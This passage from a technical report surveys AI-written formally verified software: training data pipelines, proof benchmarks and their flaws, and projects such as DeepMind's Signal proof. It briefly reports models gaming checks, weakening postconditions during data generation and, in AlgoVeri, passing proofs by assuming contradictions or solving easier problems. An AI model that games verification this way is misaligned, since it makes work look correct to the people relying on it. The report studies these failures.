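2. Dafny checks whether the specification accepts the known correct outputs and rejects altered ones. The model revises the specification if it fails.
3. ATLAS freezes the specification, and the model writes a program and its proof. The model may add postconditions at this stage but can't remove any.
4. ATLAS keeps the program if Dafny verifies it and it passes the tests.

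The second step is important because the model often responded to errors by weakening the postconditions, which made the specification easier to satisfy and less useful as an example.

ATLAS produced 2,751 verified programs, about one for every five problems. It succeeded more than twice as often on easy problems as on the hardest ones, so the collection leans towards simple programs. The researchers then turned each program into several exercises, such as writing code for a given specification or restoring deleted invariants. They also turned failed attempts into repair exercises, which brought the total to about 19,000 examples.

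Training a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, to imitate the examples raised its success rate on DafnyBench from 32.4 to 56.9 per cent. Dafny verifies 26.9 per cent of those programs without help, so the untrained model had added only 5.5 percentage points. The much larger Claude Opus 4.1, without this training, reached 89.2 per cent within ten attempts.

In a second test, where the model wrote the specification, program and proof, its success rate within five attempts rose from 15.8 to 65.8 per cent. Without the checks on specifications in step 2, the rate was only 58.4 per cent. But any verified program with a nontrivial specification counts as a success in this test, so some of the programs may have been proved to do something other than what the task asked for.

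### How far mathematical training carries over

Mathematics offers much more training material. Mathlib alone is a huge collection of proofs, and researchers have added to it by translating mathematical statements into Lean and training models to prove them. That approach does not produce verified software, which needs a program, a specification and annotations that fit together.

Some of the skill should still transfer, because software proofs also rely on arithmetic, induction and breaking a problem into lemmas. Maestro uses the same underlying models for both mathematics and programs. But these general-purpose models were also trained on a great deal of ordinary code, so their success does not show how much training on mathematical proofs helped.

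The closest thing to a direct test is informal. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the experience of a researcher at Galois, a formal methods company. In 2025, he tried several models trained to prove theorems in Lean on some example tasks and found that "none of them really helped". He admits that his trial was unsystematic. He thought the models were good at proving a given theorem, but that this was only a small part of what he needed.

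### Writing a program that is easy to prove

An AI system that writes both the program and the proof can choose a program that makes the proof simple, whereas one that has to prove existing code correct must work with the original author's choices.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a loop that goes through a list and keeps a running total. The first pass sets the total to zero and each later pass adds the current element, so the invariant has to distinguish the first pass from the others. GPT-4 tended to rewrite the program to set the total to zero before the loop and treat every pass alike, which allows a simpler invariant. The new version also adds the first element, which the original skips, so a proof would apply to a different program. AutoVerus rejects all such changes, even though this one would be good design in new code.

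Existing programs also call code that may have no formal specification. Many standard Rust functions have no counterpart that Verus can use in a proof, so someone has to describe their behaviour first. The author of new code can avoid such functions, or change the program when the proof reveals a problem, as Maestro does.

The program that is easiest to prove correct may be useless. For the Fibonacci task, a direct copy of the definition would need hardly any proof but would be far too slow. Maestro's judge therefore also rejects programs that run slower than required or don't use the requested algorithm.

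### The work beyond single theorems

A larger project involves many decisions that the basic loop takes for granted. The Galois researcher lists five kinds of work:

- deciding which concepts and theorems the project needs
- expressing them in Lean
- breaking large theorems into lemmas
- proving the lemmas
- finding out why Lean rejects something

These affect one another. In his project, a theorem turned out to be false because of the data type he had chosen. He had to replace the type and rewrite definitions and proofs that depended on it. He calls such work *proof engineering* because it resembles software engineering more than solving a set of separate problems.

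He therefore turned to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and asked it to formalize a 2009 paper he had co-written on reasoning about programs that do several things at once. The agent drew up a plan, then wrote definitions and theorems, leaving the proofs blank to fill in later. It ran Lean after each change and used the errors to correct its work. The agent did noticeably better with a tool that let it inspect unproved goals and search the code. After 2,535 lines of Lean, the project was about half finished.

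The agent occasionally completed a large task on the first attempt, but more often it needed several rounds of guidance. It was especially likely to keep repeating a failed strategy when a central definition changed. It did replace the unsuitable data type on the second attempt, under close supervision.

The most damaging mistakes were misunderstandings that produced no error message. The agent recorded them in its comments, later treated those comments as reliable, and built on them. The researcher needed his own expertise to find and undo them, and he thinks the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. Models have improved a lot since then, but more careful checking by Lean would not have caught these mistakes. Lean had checked the theorems, but most of the code was definitions, which he would still have had to audit himself.

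## How often do AI systems succeed on benchmarks, and what do the scores measure?

The Galois researcher's account covers one project. To compare systems on many tasks, researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed collections of tasks with a set way of scoring the answers. A score on one benchmark for proved software is a poor guide to a score on another, because some benchmarks supply everything except the proof, while others start from a request in English and require a specification, a program and a proof.

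In *A benchmark for vericoding*, the model receives a finished specification and writes the program and the proof. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the same task for textbook algorithms. In the CLEVER benchmark, the model starts from an English description. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER using recent agents. In Stanford's *VeriBench*, the model starts from a Python program and must write a Lean version with theorems about it. In VeriSoftBench, the model receives the program and the specification and writes only the proof. The highest reported score on VeriSoftBench comes from a press release by Logical Intelligence (2026), which makes the top-scoring agent, Aleph. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents must write and prove the code for whole software projects.

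| Benchmark | Supplied | To produce | Size | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | specification | program, proof | 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean | Dafny 82%, Verus 44%, Lean 27% (nine models combined) | September 2025 |
| Vericoding, re-run | specification | program, proof | 423 of the Lean tasks | 95% | May 2026 |
| AlgoVeri | specification, description | program, proof | 77 algorithms in each of Dafny, Verus and Lean | Dafny 43%, Verus 25%, Lean 14% | February 2026 |
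| Verina | specification | program, proof | 189 Lean tasks | 100% | 2026 |
| CLEVER | English description | specification, program, proofs about both | 161 Lean tasks | 37% by its own rule | May 2026 |
| VeriBench | Python program | Lean version, tests, theorems, proofs | 884 tasks | 16% of the reference theorems covered | 2026 |
| VeriSoftBench | specification, program | proof | 500 Lean proof obligations | 94% (company claim) | May 2026 |
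| Vero | specifications for a whole project | programs, proofs | 43 Lean projects | 27 projects completed | August 2026 |

Verina can also test whether a model writes good specifications, but the 100 per cent in the table is for programs and proofs written to a given specification.

### The 2025 scores and the re-run

In the vericoding benchmark's headline figures, a task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it. On most tasks each model had five attempts, so a task could receive up to 45. The best single model in each language solved fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.5 per cent in Dafny, and GPT-5 solved 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean.

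The team also tested whether an English description helps a model that already has the formal specification. They added descriptions to the tasks taken from Verina, about 157 each in Dafny and Verus. With the descriptions, the share of tasks solved by at least one model fell from 87.3 to 86.6 per cent in Dafny and from 46.8 to 37.8 per cent in Verus, and the team found no statistically significant improvement. This is unsurprising if the specification already covers everything the program must do. The result does not apply to tasks where the model must work out the specification from the description.

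In the 2026 re-run, Yao raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 24.6 to 95.0 per cent by adding reasoning, library search and more calls. The nine older models together had solved about 31 per cent of the same 423 Lean tasks. With the original procedure, GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than GPT-5, which had solved 22.5 per cent a year earlier. That comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.4 did no reasoning before it answered and the original paper does not state the setting for GPT-5. With Yao's changes, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini went from solving none of the tasks to solving 57 per cent.

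Most of the improvement in Lean therefore appeared when the procedure changed. Yao did not try the new procedure on the 2025 models, so the newer models may also be better at using it. By Yao's optimistic estimate, the new procedure with ten calls costs about 15 US cents per task for GPT-5.4, compared with 6 cents for the original procedure.

The original procedure also had a flaw that affected some models more than others. It read only the first block of code in each response, so if a model corrected its first draft in a later block, the correction did not count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included more than one block in 54 per cent of its responses.

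The 95 per cent covers only part of the benchmark. Yao left out groups of tasks whose specifications were mostly translated automatically from informal sources, because the quality of those specifications was less certain. The omitted tasks include two groups, one based on documentation for the NumPy mathematics library and one on CLEVER, of which the nine older models together had solved only about 8 per cent.

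### The same algorithms in three languages

The 2025 scores suggest that Dafny is much easier for models than Lean, but the tasks in the two languages differed. Zhao and colleagues add that even for the same problem, the specification could demand more in one language than in another. They therefore had experts write equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 algorithms, including ones that find shortest paths and keep search trees balanced.

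These algorithms are harder than most earlier benchmark tasks because their correctness often depends on an entire data structure. In a red–black tree, for example, a program keeps lookups fast by rearranging a few entries after each insertion. It is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement keeps the entries in order, but the full proof must show that the whole tree stays balanced.

A verified program could still use the wrong algorithm, so a language model checked each one against the description. The table gives the number of programs that passed both checks, followed in brackets by the total that the verifier or proof assistant accepted.

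| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 31 (43) | 19 (20) | 6 (7) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 33 (38) | 9 (11) | 9 (18) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 10 tries of 15 rounds each | 22 (34) | 8 (10) | 11 (20) |

Every model did best in Dafny. Dafny's solver does much of the proving, and its whole numbers have no upper limit, so models could mostly concentrate on the logic. In Verus, models often failed to write code that the tool could read. They also had to handle details of computer memory and, as the vericoding team notes, numbers that overflow. In Lean, models had to find the proof steps themselves, and they sometimes invented tactics or lemmas that do not exist. Matching the specifications may also have put Lean at a disadvantage, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some are not written as a Lean expert would write them.

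Whether Verus or Lean came last depended on the model. Results also depended on how many tries a model had. GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download, passed both checks on more Lean tasks than GPT-5.3 Codex, but it had ten separate tries at each task.

Some of the programs that failed the second check relied on cheats, such as assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others solved an easier problem. For example, one task asked for *union-find*, a method for recording which items belong to the same group, with path compression, a refinement that speeds up later lookups. Models sometimes left out path compression, and the proof still succeeded because the specification did not cover speed.

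In the Maestro experiments, ordinary coding agents solved 69 to 71 of 77 Lean tasks based on well-known algorithms. Judging by their number and subject, these are probably the AlgoVeri tasks. The agents used newer models and could work for much longer, which might help just as much with Dafny and Verus. Lean may no longer be so far behind those tools, but these results are not enough to tell whether the gap has narrowed.

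### When the answer key is wrong

CLEVER's 161 problems come from HumanEval, an older collection of short Python exercises. The agent first writes a specification from the English description and proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. When CLEVER appeared in 2025, the best systems completed one problem.

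Sosso and colleagues ran three agents on it, and the best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59. The original tests had used older models and a limit of ten minutes. When they examined the failures, they found that much of the remaining difficulty came from mistakes in the benchmark:

- In 80 problems, the reference specification was arguably wrong.
- In 13 others, the English description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference.
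- Four problems were impossible as set. Two of these depend on open mathematical conjectures, one about the Collatz sequence and one about prime Fibonacci numbers.

CLEVER's authors reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 problems as defective.

In 21 problems, the reference was based on a misreading of the English description. Errors in writing the requirement in Lean were more common. The most frequent of these, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the largest-element task, the correct statement would be "if the list is not empty, then the result is its largest element". The faulty version, "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element", is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it for every list.

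Other mistakes made the specification too weak, and these did not prevent a proof. Each agent proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the faulty references. A benchmark that counted only successful proofs would have recorded these proofs as successes.

CLEVER's test of equivalence has a loophole too. It treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both:

for every program f: (f meets P on every input) ⇔ (f meets Q on every input).

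Two specifications P and Q count as equivalent if every program f that meets one also meets the other. If no program can meet either, this is trivially true, even when P and Q describe unrelated tasks. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

The researchers also scored the agents without relying on the faulty references. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 159 of the 161 problems, or 98.8 per cent. For 151 of the 157 problems that were possible, it also proved a program correct against its own valid specification. However, the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected Claude's work. The CLEVER team confirmed the faults in the references but did not check the replacements.

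Scores under the original rule therefore understate what the agents can do, while the new score relies on a weaker check. Claude met the original rule on 59 of the 78 problems (76 per cent) with a sound reference and no other defect. Most of the rest may not be errors, since an agent can write a sensible specification that differs from the reference on inputs the description never mentions. Claude's attempts to list every reasonable reading hardly helped. Of the 290 further specifications it wrote for problems it had not yet matched, only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

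Logical Intelligence claims that Aleph scored 100 per cent on Verina and that the benchmark's developers confirmed the result. This is plausible, since four ordinary agents in the Maestro experiments also solved all 189 tasks. But according to Zhao and colleagues, the company Harmonic reported errors in 10 per cent of Verina's specifications. Unless somebody has corrected them since, a perfect score includes proofs that some programs meet incorrect specifications. It is also unclear from the press release whether Aleph wrote its own specifications or was given them.

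### Programs that pass the tests but have no proof

Most coding benchmarks use tests only. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that this is no longer good enough because the best models now pass nearly all the tests on some benchmarks. Suppose a program fails on one input in 10,000. The probability that it passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests is

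(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

so the tests would miss the bug about nine times out of ten. Carefully chosen tests do better, but only for kinds of failure that somebody has anticipated. When other researchers added tests to HumanEval, about a third of the solutions that had previously passed turned out to be wrong.

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often a model can prove programs that pass the tests. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 the specifications from Verina and from an early version of VeriBench with 153 tasks. The experiment had four steps:

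1. The model writes a program, with up to three retries if Lean cannot read it.
2. Lean runs the tests that come with the task.
3. If the program passes, the model has up to 50 attempts to prove that it meets the specification.
4. If these fail, the model has up to 50 attempts to prove that the program violates the specification on some permitted input.

| Tasks | Model | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong |
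|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina (189) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 142 | 29 | 0 |
| Verina (189) | GPT-5.1 | 136 | 35 | 0 |
| VeriBench (153) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| VeriBench (153) | GPT-5.1 | 44 | 1 | 0 |

The models proved only a fifth to a quarter of the Verina programs that had passed the tests, and almost none of the VeriBench programs. The unproved programs may still be correct. The models found no counterexamples to them, but may have been unable to find and prove any that exist. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a gap in evidence, not a measure of how often tests accept wrong programs.

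The size of the gap depends heavily on the help the model receives. On the same 189 Verina tasks, Yao's GPT-5.4 solved 21.7 per cent with the old procedure, close to the 15 to 19 per cent in this experiment, and 96.3 per cent with the new one. Amrollahi and colleagues also allowed many attempts, but limited each response to 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words of English. Their models had to prove a program they could not change, whereas Yao's could rewrite it to make the proof easier. The gap on Verina reflects how hard proving was with those models and tools, and better ones have since nearly closed it.

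The case for proofs doesn't depend on the size of that gap, because even a weak prover gives certainty that the programs it proves meet their specifications. Proof benchmarks can also become too easy. Several agents now solve every task on Verina, so its scores no longer distinguish between them.

### Stating the theorems as well

VeriBench has grown to 884 tasks. In each, the agent receives a Python program and must write a Lean version, tests, preconditions, theorems about what the program does, and proofs of those theorems. The agent chooses which theorems to state. A reference file lists the properties that matter, and a language model estimates how many of them the agent's theorems cover.

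In one pair of tasks, two programs copy data from a source into a destination. The unsafe program copies item by item and fails if the source is too long, while the safe one first checks the lengths and copies only if the data will fit. A theorem that describes only the result of a successful copy doesn't capture this difference. The reference theorem is that whenever the safe program copies, the source is no longer than the destination.

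OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. Lean accepted all its files, but only 24 per cent of its theorems had complete proofs. Lean can accept a file with unfinished proofs because an author can mark a missing proof with the word `sorry`. The agent's theorems covered about 10 per cent of the reference properties. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage, at 16 per cent, but Lean accepted only 21 per cent of its files.

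Stanford concludes that the main difficulty is stating the right theorems. Agents in the audit of CLEVER wrote valid specifications for nearly every problem, but CLEVER's exercises are short and the audit accepted any reasonable reading of them. VeriBench, by contrast, requires particular properties that the agent has to think of unprompted, so an agent can lose points for leaving out an important property or for stating a different one that is just as useful.

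The measurements are also rough. In a separate check, a language model's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. VeriBench's launch page reports that curators checked every reference theorem for a complete proof, but also reports a rate of unfinished proofs in the reference files of about 0.57. The low coverage scores are good evidence that agents do not reproduce the references, but weaker evidence that their own theorems are inadequate.

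### Familiar tasks and whole projects

Some high scores may partly reflect memorization. Models train on much of the public internet, which may include a benchmark's solutions, a problem researchers call *contamination*. A model might then reproduce those solutions without being able to solve similar problems. OpenAI gives GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, just before the vericoding benchmark appeared, but Yao points out that later stages of training could still have included the benchmark's tasks. To avoid contaminating future models' training data, Sosso and colleagues published only digital fingerprints of their agents' CLEVER solutions and share the solutions on request.

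Most of these tasks are also small. The vericoding team says its tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, and most require a single function. In a real project, a function may depend on definitions in many other files, and changing it may invalidate proofs elsewhere.

VeriSoftBench takes its 500 proof obligations from existing open-source projects in Lean. In a press release, Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph proved 94 per cent of them, compared with 69 per cent for Harmonic's Aristotle and 65 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The release does not give the time or computing each system had, so the comparison may not be fair. The task is narrower than writing verified software, because people have already written the program, divided the work into theorems and chosen definitions that make the proofs possible.

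Vero requires the agent to write the programs too. Ye and colleagues built its 43 projects from 30 Python code collections and 13 verified projects in Dafny, Verus or Rocq (formerly Coq). The 43 projects cover areas such as cryptography, blockchains and distributed systems. People and AI agents translated each project into Lean, so models had no existing Lean proofs of these tasks to memorize.

The agent receives the definitions, the type of each function and the specifications, and must fill in the functions and proofs. In a small banking example, one function creates an account and another reads its balance. The specification requires a balance of zero after creating an account that did not already exist. This involves both functions, so the agent has to write them to work together.

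On Vero, an agent gets credit for a project only if it proves every specification, and there are 63 per project on average. An agent with an independent 99 per cent chance of proving each one would complete a project of that size only about 53 per cent of the time (0.99^63). Real specifications are not independent, because hard ones tend to occur together, but the example shows why Vero's scores look low beside scores that count each proof separately.

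The best of the four combinations of model and agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. It proved no specifications on the hardest projects. All four combinations failed on the same ten projects, even when Ye and colleagues supplied working programs and asked only for the proofs.

Being free to write the program helped agents on easier projects, where they could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. On harder projects, changes to the program broke proofs in other files. The agents also tended to work on each specification separately instead of first building the shared lemmas they needed.

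Ye and colleagues took more care than most to prevent cheating and find faulty specifications. Their grader copies only the parts the agent may edit into a fresh version of the project, and it rejects proofs that rely on assumptions the agent added. An agent can challenge a task by proving that no program could meet the specification, or that the supplied program violates it. While the benchmark was being prepared, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, but they cannot expose a specification that is merely too weak.

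## Has AI-written proof worked on software in real use?

The projects in Vero are Lean translations, so an agent that completes one has proved nothing about the original code. Code in real use is harder to verify, because programmers usually wrote it to be fast and compatible with other software, without planning to prove it correct. Before language models could help, verified software for real use was rare and very expensive.

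### What proofs cost before AI

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use the memory and the processor. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report that they proved its 8,700 lines of C code correct with about 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2. If a working year has 1,700 hours, each line of C cost about four hours of proof work.

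CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. It comes with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original C program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Leroy's 2009 paper, *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, reports that the work took 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years. CompCert kept growing, and later accounts give about 100,000 lines and six person-years.

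A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so ten people can do 20 person-years of work in two years. Press reports sometimes confuse person-years with calendar years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, seL4 "purportedly took twenty years to prove" and CompCert took six. Comparing those figures with the four weeks AI agents took to finish a project makes the agents look even faster than they were.

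### Signal's encryption, down to the machine instructions

The most ambitious attempt so far to verify existing software with AI is a four-week project on libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. The protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes the Google DeepMind system that the team used to prove security properties of libsignal.

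The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. *PQXDH* starts a conversation. It lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline, because that person has already left the necessary information on a server. The *Triple Ratchet* then keeps changing the encryption keys. In simplified form, part of it works like this:

- message key = F(chain key, 1)
- next chain key = F(chain key, 2)

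F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a thief copies the chain key from Alice's phone just before her fifth message. He can compute the keys for that message and later ones, but he can't recover the first four keys if the phone has deleted them. This property is called *forward secrecy*.

The two phones shut the thief out again by mixing a fresh secret into the chain key. He then can't compute the keys that follow, unless he still has access to one of the phones and can copy the fresh secret too. This protection is called *post-compromise security*.

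A coding mistake could break either property even if the protocol's design is perfect. For example, a program might keep an old chain key in memory that it should have deleted. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore wanted a proof about the code itself.

### How the agents built the proof

The accounts by Tom's Hardware and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe roughly these steps:

1. The researchers set the scope of the work and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving statements and coordinating the others.
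2. Agents wrote a model in Lean of the processor and operating system, covering instructions, registers, memory and system calls.
3. Researchers and agents turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents running on DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon model wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol.
5. They wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect the compiled program to the specifications.
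6. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to examine.

The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

The fifth step accounts for four-fifths of the Lean code because the proof applies to machine code. Most verification projects prove something about the source code and assume the compiler translates it correctly, as in the original seL4 proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues started from the compiled program in AArch64, the instruction set most phones use, so a compiler error could not invalidate the proof.

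The price is an enormous amount of detail. One AArch64 instruction, `add x0, x1, x2`, adds the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the processor, and puts the sum in a third. The model has to describe its effect exactly:

new x0 = (x1 + x2) mod 2^64.

The "mod" is needed because a register holds only 64 bits, so a sum that is too large wraps round to a smaller number. Computing the next chain key takes a long series of such instructions. The proof has to show that together they produce the right key and don't change anything else that matters in memory. A person would find this work very tedious, but agents can do much of it in parallel.

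Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines to know that the proofs are valid. But the result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, whose accuracy the proof assistant's kernel cannot check. These lines are only 0.4 per cent of the total, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel. If the processor model described one instruction wrongly, the proof would hold for the model but might not hold for the real processor.

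The 1 per cent that the agents flagged is harder to interpret. If it means 1 per cent of all the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to examine. Accounts also differ on the size of the proof. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", less than half the figure in the paper. Line counts are also a poor measure of achievement, because an AI-written proof may be much longer than it needs to be.

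### What the Signal proof covers

The proof covers only part of Signal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the researchers linked libsignal to a small command-line program and verified that program, which sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proof does not cover group chats, backups, the phone app itself or key generation. The omission of key generation matters because an attacker who could predict the keys could read the messages without contradicting any of the theorems.

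The proof also assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic components are correct. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that contracts and assumptions stand in for them. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but somebody still has to prove that each component fulfils its contract.

The researchers used two kinds of proof, which give different degrees of assurance. A *symbolic* proof treats encryption as a perfect box that opens only with the right key. The attacker may read, block and alter messages, but can't exploit a mathematical weakness in the encryption. A *computational* proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with realistic computing power. It shows that whoever breaks the protocol could also break one of the basic parts it is built from, such as the one-way function. In simplified form,

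Pr[attacker breaks the protocol] ≤ n × Pr[attacker breaks a basic part] + a tiny error,

where n depends on things like the number of messages. If breaking the basic parts is infeasible, so is breaking the protocol.

For Signal, the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. The newest protection, which keeps the opening handshake secret from a future quantum computer, rests on a symbolic proof, the more idealized kind. As Libnanews points out, the handshake protocol, PQXDH, also still relies on a classical assumption to confirm who is at the other end, so not all of its protection is post-quantum.

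To check the method, the researchers restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate test version. The agents proved that each faulty version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is much better evidence than a failed proof, which might only mean that the prover was too weak. It also shows that the specifications were strong enough to exclude these two bugs. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and two examples are too few to estimate how many unknown bugs the specifications would exclude.

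The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the practical gain for users is greater confidence in code that was already good, and that earlier verification had covered smaller portions of the code.

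### Four weeks, with a head start

DeepMind says the work took four weeks and that such a task has historically taken expert teams years. If the paper's nine authors all worked full time for those four calendar weeks, they spent about three-quarters of a person-year, though other people may have contributed. DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost, and millions of lines of agent-written proof could require a great deal of computing. But a large saving in human labour seems likely, because seL4's smaller proof about source code took 20 person-years.

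In passages that Tom's Hardware quotes, the researchers say that they spent most of their effort on specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also describe writing specifications for real code as a stress test for the published literature.

They could also build on earlier work. Signal publishes its protocols and code, and experts had been analysing both for years. When Signal introduced PQXDH, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) examined the design with two verification tools, ProVerif and CryptoVerif, in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*. They found some issues and worked with Signal's developers to improve the protocol. Their proofs covered only the design and did not show whether the code followed it.

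A later project, described in Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, proved properties of the actual code of SPQR, the new post-quantum part of Signal's ratchet. Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, set up the proofs to be checked automatically whenever an engineer changes the code. The checks raise an error if the change breaks an invariant and might, for example, make the program crash. The proofs cover only the core of SPQR and establish less than DeepMind's theorems do, but Signal's engineers can maintain and extend them as part of their normal work.

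The DeepMind proof could be hard to maintain because it applies to one compiled program, and almost any change to the source produces different machine code. Much of the old proof might be reusable, and agents could repair the rest. But to keep the proof current, Signal would need somebody to update it for every release and review the specifications again whenever the protocol changes.

Like DeepMind, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, want to see Signal verified in Lean. In April 2026, they announced *Signal Shot*, a public challenge to do it. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that they launched it at a Paris workshop for researchers and practitioners. Tegmark's slides showed that contributors coordinate by picking tasks from a public list, sharing AI tools, and using a map of which functions call which others and how far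 the verification of each has progressed. One of the efforts he presented is a Lean proof of curve25519-dalek, a library that does some of Signal's basic arithmetic.

According to UA.News, DeepMind acknowledges that Signal's earlier verification work made its own analysis faster. Kohli and Chaudhuri told the press that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol "like this" by any method. The paper makes a more precise claim, that these are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. "Unmodified" matters because earlier teams often wrote new code that was easier to verify.

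### An elliptic-curve library for $466.99

Other researchers have used AI to verify the kind of low-level component that the Signal proof assumes is correct. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) applies a system called CryptoProver to the curve25519-dalek library. People supply a contract for each of the library's public functions. CryptoProver then writes the proofs and the specifications for the internal functions, without changing the code that runs. Verus checks the proofs.

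The internal specifications are a large part of the work, as multiplication shows. Curve25519-dalek calculates with numbers of about 255 bits, which are too long for a 64-bit register. One version of the library splits each number into five pieces:

a = a₀ + 2^51·a₁ + 2^102·a₂ + 2^153·a₃ + 2^204·a₄.

A contract for multiplication only needs to require that the result equals a × b, give or take a multiple of the prime number 2^255 − 19. To prove this, the prover also has to show that no intermediate sum becomes too large. One of these sums is

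a₀b₀ + 19·(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁).

If every piece is below 2^54, each product is below 2^108, and the whole sum is below 77 × 2^108. That is less than 2^115, so it fits in the 128 bits available. "Every piece is below 2^54" is an internal specification. Users of the library never see it, but every function that calls the multiplication has to guarantee it. A prover has to find hundreds of such facts or work them out from the code, and they all have to be consistent with one another.

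The new proof reportedly took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99, while the earlier verification of the library took three people five months. The two tasks weren't the same, however. CryptoProver was given its contracts, whereas a team that starts from the code alone has to decide what to prove. The underlying model may also have learned from the earlier proof if that proof was public, though Sun and colleagues describe theirs as new and independent.

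Their second example avoids that doubt because nobody had verified it before. ChaCha20 is a method of encryption defined in a public standard, RFC 8439, and CryptoProver verified an implementation from the RustCrypto project against it. The standard is so exact that it is already close to a formal specification. It builds the cipher from steps like this one, on 32-bit numbers a, b and d:

1. Replace a with a + b, dropping any carry beyond 32 bits.
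2. Replace d with the exclusive-or of d and a, which compares them bit by bit.
3. Rotate the bits of d to the left by 16 places.

Writing the formal specification requires little interpretation here. However, the proof covers only the portable version of the code. Cryptographic libraries often include faster versions for particular processors, and a computer that uses one of those runs unproved code.

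### Microsoft's verified Rust

Microsoft is verifying new parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the method. Engineers turn the algorithm in a published standard into a formal specification in Lean. Separately, a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust program into a Lean model. People and AI agents then prove that the model meets the specification.

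Aeneas makes the proofs simpler by removing most of the reasoning about memory. Suppose a Rust function adds 1 to a variable that belongs to another part of the program:

```
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

In many languages, a proof would have to show that no other part of the program was using the same variable at that moment. Rust's rules guarantee this, so Aeneas can translate the function into a mathematical one that takes the old value and returns the new one, or reports an error if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The proof then needs only arithmetic. It does depend on Aeneas and the Rust compiler both translating correctly, while the machine-code proof for Signal depends on neither.

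*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) takes the same approach and reports a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust, far less than an engineer's time would have cost for a line of seL4. The figure applies to short, heavily mathematical functions with exact standards, so multiplying it by the size of another program would give an unreliable estimate.

Microsoft's engineers can get verified code into SymCrypt by writing new Rust that suits their tools and replacing old code with it one algorithm at a time. DeepMind, like Sun and colleagues, instead accepted existing code as it was.

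### Security software that passed every proof and failed on the first packet

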